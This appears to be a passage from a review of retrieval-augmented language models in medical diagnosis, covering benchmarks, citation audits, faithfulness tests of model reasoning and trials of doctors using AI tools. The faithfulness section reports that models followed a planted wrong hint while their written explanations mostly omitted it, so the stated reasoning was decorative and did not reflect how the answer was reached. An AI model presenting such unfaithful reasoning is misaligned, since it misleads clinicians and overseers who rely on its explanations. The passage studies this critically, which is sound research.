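The classifier's 91.7% is weak evidence of how it would perform on real patients, because the team generated both its training and its test curves from the same networks, each based on five patients. The study also has no run in which GPT-4o-mini received the classifier's choices without any patterns, so it can't show how many diagnoses GPT-4o-mini dropped for reasons unrelated to the patterns.

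### Diagnosing before using the sources

One possible safeguard is to tell the model to make its own diagnosis first and let it overrule the sources. Adewuyi, Sotome and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MamaBench* on pregnancy and childhood illnesses. Three clinicians wrote 217 pairs of cases in the words of a patient or parent. In one case, a ten-day-old baby, delivered at 37 weeks by a traditional birth attendant, refuses to eat. The second case in each pair changes as few details as possible to make a different diagnosis correct. The changed detail may be a symptom, the severity, a risk factor, the timing or another illness.

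These changes are hard for a similarity search to detect. The embeddings of the two versions of a case had a cosine similarity of about 0.94, so a search tends to return nearly the same passages for both. For the altered case, those passages may support the original diagnosis, which is now wrong.

Adewuyi and colleagues sorted 113 failures into four types and wrote an instruction for each:

| Type of failure | Failures | Instruction |
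|---|---|---|
| Missed critical information | 55 (48.7%) | Analyse all the clinical details |
| Too little reasoning | 36 (31.9%) | Match the specific level of severity |
| Factual error | 12 (10.6%) | Check first for reasons to avoid a treatment |
| Too much reasoning | 10 (8.8%) | State the conclusion decisively |

The instructions also tell the model to diagnose from the patient's account before consulting the passages, to overrule them if its clinical reasoning differs, and to check that the diagnosis explains all the key findings. The full method also improves the search. A small model extracts the details of the case. The system checks which of them the first five passages cover, then searches for how each detail they omit would change the patient's care.

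In the table, a pair counts as right only if the model diagnosed both versions correctly. The last column gives the share of correctly diagnosed original cases for which the model misdiagnosed the altered version.

| Model and method | Original case right | Pair right | Failed after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, conventional RAG, two passages | 77.4% | 46.5% | 39.9% |
| GPT-4o, conventional RAG, five passages | 71.4% | 43.3% | 39.4% |
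| GPT-4o, five passages and the instructions | 75.1% | 46.5% | 38.0% |
| GPT-4o, full method | 77.0% | 49.3% | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.4, unaided | 77.4% | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, unaided | 82.0% | 60.8% | 25.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, full method | 81.6% | 65.0% | 20.3% |

With five passages, the instructions raised the number of correct pairs from 94 to 101. But GPT-4o also got 101 right with two passages and no special instructions, so the instructions only made up for the harm done by the extra passages. The full method got 107, six more than the simplest system. Claude gained nine pairs over its unaided score. Both gains are small enough that the test needs repeating.

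Adewuyi and colleagues conclude that conventional retrieval does not help, but they report no result for GPT-4o without retrieval. Instead, they compare GPT-4o using retrieval with a different model, Kimi K2.5, which failed about as often without it. They also did not test conventional retrieval with Claude, so Claude's gain could come from the search, the instructions or both.

They also did not test the order separately, because the prompt always combined it with the permission to overrule and the other instructions. The passages were in the prompt too, so they could influence the diagnosis that the model was supposed to make without them. A proper test would withhold the passages until the model had committed to a diagnosis, as a reason-first system does, and would vary the permission to overrule independently. Diagnosing first also risks premature closure, which was common in the oral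 examinations.

### Finding the first faulty step

When an answer turns out to be wrong, developers need to know whether the source or the reasoning failed first. Jiao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doctor-RAG*, trained a model to read the complete record of a failed attempt, find the earliest mistake and restart from there. It asks these questions in order:

1. Is the answer right but in the wrong form? If so, the system rewrites only the answer.
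2. Did the passages contain enough evidence? If so, the reasoning failed. The system returns to the first faulty step and reasons again from the same passages.
3. If evidence was missing, was the query sensible? If so, the search tool failed. The system rewords the query and retrieves more passages.
4. Did the query itself come from a mistake, such as a false assumption? If so, the system discards everything from that query onwards and makes a new plan.

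The search for parvovirus in the child with ehrlichiosis would be an example of the last kind of failure, and rewording the query would only have retrieved more text about parvovirus.

Jiao and colleagues tested Doctor-RAG on three sets of general-knowledge questions, with Wikipedia as the source. Despite its name, it has not been tested on medical questions. The model's diagnosis of the error matched a larger model's 81.3% of the time, but only 62.0% for misdirected queries. Across six combinations of models and search systems, Doctor-RAG repaired 12.4% to 22.5% of the wrong answers on average, while starting over repaired 6.9% to 16.6%.

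Doctor-RAG also started from answers already known to be wrong, whereas a doctor usually has no known correct answer to check against during diagnosis. It has no category for a false or outdated source. If an old guideline led a model to abandon a correct diagnosis, Doctor-RAG could classify the error as a reasoning or search failure, but its repairs would not remove the guideline from the library.

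## Whether doctors can check the output and diagnose better with it

A doctor who gets a diagnosis from one of these systems usually doesn't know the correct answer and has to judge the diagnosis from the citations and written reasoning. These may lead the doctor to believe that the diagnosis is right, that the sources support it, and that the written steps show how the model reached it. Any one of these beliefs can be true without the others. In the hiker's case, a system could correctly name spotted fever but cite a page about tick-proof clothing. It could quote a guideline accurately and still diagnose Lyme disease. It could also give sound medical reasons for spotted fever when it had actually chosen the disease because the user's message mentioned it.

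### Whether the sources support the statements

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes SourceCheckup, a program that tests models' citations. It generates medical questions, collects models' answers with their sources, splits each answer into single statements, and uses a language model to judge whether the cited pages support each one. Doctors also judged a sample. In the preprint, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), GPT-4's judgments matched the doctors' 88% of the time, so the program's figures are good estimates but not exact counts.

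Even GPT-4o with web search gave no adequate source for about 30% of its statements, and nearly half of its responses contained at least one such statement. A spot check can easily miss the problem. If two of the five statements in a response lack support, a doctor who checks one at random has a 60% chance of picking a supported one. Evaluators in *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) similarly choose one factual claim from each output and try to verify it in PubMed.

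In the more recent audit by Kim and colleagues, doctors traced each citation by hand and found that fewer than half of the cited passages were relevant. *MedCite*, by Wang, Tan and colleagues, improved the quality of medical citations by searching and citing in several passes. But even a perfect citation shows only that the source contains the statement. The source may be out of date or describe a disease that the patient doesn't have.

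### Whether the steps produced the answer

A doctor can open the sources a model cites, but can't see whether the model used its written reasoning to reach its answer. Researchers test this indirectly by changing the question or the reasoning steps and checking whether the answer changes.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 MedQA questions. Each model gave up to five reasoning steps and had to quote the words of the question it relied on for each. The team then blanked out the quoted words for one step at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer, which the team considers a sign that models often justify an answer after choosing it.

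A low figure may only mean that exam questions contain more clues than the diagnosis requires, because the experiment removes evidence from the case and leaves the model free to write new steps. One question describes a baby boy with repeated bacterial infections, light skin, silver hair, and white blood cells containing large pockets of microbes. Together these findings suggest Chediak-Higashi syndrome, an inherited immune disorder, and a good doctor would probably keep that diagnosis if any one of them were missing.

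Afolabi and colleagues also report that removals corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they made right ones wrong. That comparison is misleading, because ChatGPT started with only 8 wrong answers and 92 right ones. Overall, the removals lowered its average accuracy by 2 points.

Their experiment with hints gives stronger evidence. The team added a line to each question saying that a particular option was correct. The table shows the results when the hint was wrong.

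| Model | Chose the hinted answer | Fall in accuracy | Explanations that mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | 65 points | Almost none |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 69 points | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74 points | Almost none |

A model trained to follow instructions may have treated the hint as an instruction. The explanations are still a problem because they give the reader medical reasons for an answer that one line of the prompt determined. A referral letter that names a suspected disease, or a doctor's own guess typed into the question, could plausibly have a similar effect.

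*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint that influenced its answer. Its tests used general-knowledge and science questions, with a hint that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. The written steps may well contribute to an answer along with the hint. But a doctor who doesn't know that the hint influenced the answer is misled whether or not the steps also contributed.

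In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran a larger set of tests on 14 models, 11 of them open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They first edited the questions, for example by changing "reports fever" to "does not report fever", swapping "acute" and "chronic", or altering the patient's age or sex. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. So it was usually reasonable for a model to keep its answer, but one would expect its reasoning to reflect the new detail.

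The new detail appeared in the open models' reasoning in only 10.5% of cases. In 72.9%, the detail was missing and the answer stayed the same, and in the remaining 17% or so, it was missing but the answer changed. For example, when the team changed "acute" to "chronic" in a question about which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, Llama-3.1-8B's reasoning still described the acute illness, and it recommended the same drug. The test can't rule out that a model processed a detail and left it out as unimportant. Paraphrasing doesn't explain the result, though, because the 72.9% figure was 74.3% when a language model was used to judge the reasoning by its meaning.

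Xu and colleagues then damaged the reasoning by cutting it in half, deleting or reordering steps, changing a decisive word, or inserting filler. They had the model continue from there to a final answer. Accuracy changed by no more than about 1.7 points in 12 of the 14 models, including GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original question stayed in the prompt, so a model could ignore the damaged steps and solve the question again. These models therefore didn't need intact reasoning to answer multiple-choice questions, though they may still sometimes use it.

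*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports an even smaller effect. Across 486 medical questions, removing any one step changed the answer less than 2% of the time. The paper distinguishes "decoration", where reasoning doesn't improve accuracy and no step matters, from "scaffolding", where reasoning improves accuracy but the individual steps are interchangeable. The five-step prompt for rare diseases, which greatly raised DeepSeek's accuracy on genes, could be scaffolding. If so, a doctor would be wrong to treat step 4 as the reason for the answer, even though writing the steps had helped.

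The experiments by Afolabi, Xu and their colleagues all used multiple-choice questions. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review of evaluation methods, calls the faithfulness of reasoning the clearest gap in the field and recommends similar tests on differential diagnoses that the model writes itself.

Xu and colleagues point out that a model's written reasoning may help a reader check the answer even if it didn't produce that answer, just as one can check an argument without knowing how its author came to believe the conclusion. Savage and colleagues found false steps much more often in explanations of wrong answers than of right ones, so a doctor who finds one has good reason to doubt the diagnosis. Sound steps are weaker evidence that the diagnosis is right, because a model can write them for an answer it reached in some other way.

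### General models against clinical search tools

Many doctors already use tools that answer from medical sources. OpenEvidence draws on the medical literature and cites its sources, and UpToDate Expert AI comes from the publisher of a widely used clinical reference work. In June 2026, Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, published a study in *Nature Medicine* comparing these two products with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes the study and the dispute that followed.

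The team first used 500 questions from MedQA and HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations with marking schemes, and had three AI models mark the responses. Peer reviewers objected that the general models might have been trained on the published answers. The team then added 100 questions based on real queries from doctors. Three physicians from a panel of twelve rated each response for correctness, clarity, completeness and safety, without knowing which system had produced it. The general models outperformed both clinical tools.

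OpenEvidence called for a retraction, alleging "a massive undisclosed conflict of interest" and serious flaws in the method. The company said it had refused the researchers access to its software, which they wanted for a competing product of their own. Oermann stood by the results and said the team had disclosed its relevant interests. UpToDate objected that the study used a small sample that others couldn't reproduce and had no rigorous standard for a correct answer. The researchers had published their marking scheme and some sample questions, but not the full set.

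Two outside experts, Adam Rodman and Marzyeh Ghassemi, found the physicians' ratings the most convincing part. Ghassemi added that general models write more fluently, which would help them in an overall judgement.

Even if the ratings are sound, they don't measure the effect of retrieval, because the products also differ in their underlying models, instructions, sources and writing style. A weak model with excellent retrieval could score lower than a strong model with none. Measuring the effect would require testing the same model on the same questions with and without retrieval, as Kim and colleagues did.

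Another comparison published that month had the opposite result. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 US physicians compared pairs of answers to 620 questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence. Each physician rated only questions from their own specialty. In the table, each score is the percentage of comparisons that a system won minus the percentage it lost. The scores come from the physicians who saw the answers without citations, who were most of the group.

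| System | Accuracy | Clinical usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 | +29.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | +3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −13.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −19.4 |

All three general models could search the web, so the study didn't compare retrieval with no retrieval either. OpenEvidence also ran the survey, emailing 12,000 physicians, of whom 1.2% completed the evaluation. The authors weren't affiliated with the company and fixed their analysis in advance. Physicians who didn't use OpenEvidence also preferred it, though by a smaller margin. On questions from HealthBench, its lead on accuracy fell to 14.1 points.

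The choice of questions may explain part of the disagreement. Feng and colleagues note that the NYU questions came from a hospital's ChatGPT service, while their own came from OpenEvidence. In each study, the kind of product that supplied the questions did better. Doctors may use the two products for different problems. Rodman, for example, uses OpenEvidence to look up a drug dose and a general model for a second opinion on a difficult case.

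### Trials of doctors with and without assistance

Tretow, Ergon and colleagues pooled studies of doctors who diagnosed cases with and without a language model. The first version of their meta-analysis, *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (2025), covered 15 studies and 498 physicians. An update through June 2026, summarised in Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026), covers 42.

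Both versions found a small benefit. The updated estimate is a Hedges' g of 0.22 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.27). Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary. If doctors' scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.22 means the average assisted doctor would do better than about 59% of unassisted ones. Most of the studies were preprints or used simulated cases. The estimate also combines different kinds of tools, so it doesn't show whether tools that retrieve sources help more.

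The ALLIANCE trial did test a tool that retrieves sources. Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026) gave difficult rheumatology cases to 82 physicians at seven hospitals in two countries. One group used Prof. Valmed, a certified diagnostic product that the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva describes as a retrieval-augmented language model. The other group could use any resource except a language model, according to the listing on Syfrah. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) gives the main results:

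| Measure | Prof. Valmed | Other resources |
|---|---|---|
| Top diagnosis right before assistance | 22.2% | 23.3% |
| Top diagnosis right after assistance | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |

The two groups improved by almost the same amount, but the doctors using Prof. Valmed took less than half as long. Saving nearly two minutes per case would be useful in a busy clinic.

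The trial doesn't contradict the meta-analysis. With about 41 doctors in each group, the standard error of g is roughly 0.22, as large as the average benefit that Tretow and colleagues found. A trial this small would usually fail to detect a benefit of that size. The control group could also consult reference works, so the trial compared two ways of finding medical information and can't show what either adds to an unaided doctor.

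Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues found the opposite trade-off between speed and accuracy in a related trial. Medical students diagnosed more accurately with a language model than with conventional resources, but took 505 seconds per case instead of 287. The assisted students also did better than the model alone. They may have gained more because they knew less at the start or spent longer weighing the model's suggestions.

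Results in routine care are less encouraging. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) compared health workers' decisions with the judgement of on-site doctors and with laboratory tests. On average, language model assistance didn't significantly improve the workers' agreement with the doctors or their detection of the tested conditions. Academic physicians who later reviewed a selected sample did see signs of better care for long-term risks.

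The small test of Deep-DxSearch comes closer to isolating the value of a trained search system, because the three doctors also had an ordinary reasoning model for comparison.

### Over-reliance and the effect of visible sources

Doctors over-rely on a system when they accept its wrong suggestions, sometimes in place of their own correct diagnoses. The summary of ALLIANCE reports over-reliance and persistent overconfidence among participants, and the trial's figures show how much better they could have done.

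ACDIS's *AI tool quicker, not more accurate than humans when diagnosing rheum disease* reports that Prof. Valmed, on its own, ranked the right disease first in 33.3% of cases. The doctors in that group were right in 22.2% of cases before using it. If they had always recognised which of the two diagnoses was right, their accuracy would have been between 33.3%, if the tool had solved every case they had, and 55.5%, if the two had solved entirely different cases. They ended at 33.3%, the bottom of this range. Unless the tool had solved every case the doctors had solved alone, they must have given up some right answers of their own or rejected some right suggestions.

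Visible sources could reduce over-reliance if doctors used them to catch mistakes, but a doctor who spends 94 seconds on a case has little time to open and read several references. Even unread, the sources could make a wrong answer more convincing.

Feng and colleagues' experiment showed citations to a random third of the physicians and hid them from the rest. OpenEvidence led in both groups. Among physicians who saw no citations, its largest lead, 38.8 points, was for the quality of its sources. Some answers name a guideline in the text, but these physicians were largely judging how well sourced an answer seemed. They spent a median of 127 seconds on each pair of answers, hardly enough to verify either one. Physicians who rated the same pair agreed only slightly more than chance would predict on which answer was easier to verify.

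The experiment measured which answer doctors preferred, not whether citations made them accept more wrong answers. A direct test would give doctors the same wrong diagnosis with no source, with a source that supports it, and with an irrelevant source, and count how many accept it in each condition. The test would also need correct diagnoses, because a warning that made doctors reject every diagnosis would also reduce the number of wrong ones they accept.

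According to IntuitionLabs' *Comparing Diagnostic Accuracy*, the first version of the meta-analysis found that models' explanations improved doctors' accuracy on average, but it also included a warning that invented explanations could mislead them. Lay people may be more easily misled. When Afolabi and colleagues showed answers from three models to five physicians and ten lay people, the physicians rated some models clearly higher than others for accuracy and completeness, while the lay people trusted all three about equally.

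Checking citations also can't reveal a disease that the system never considered, as when the hiker's search returned only passages about Lyme disease. Doctors would use the time better by looking for findings that the diagnosis doesn't explain. The hiker's low platelets and low sodium are unusual in Lyme disease, and a doctor can notice that without reading the references.
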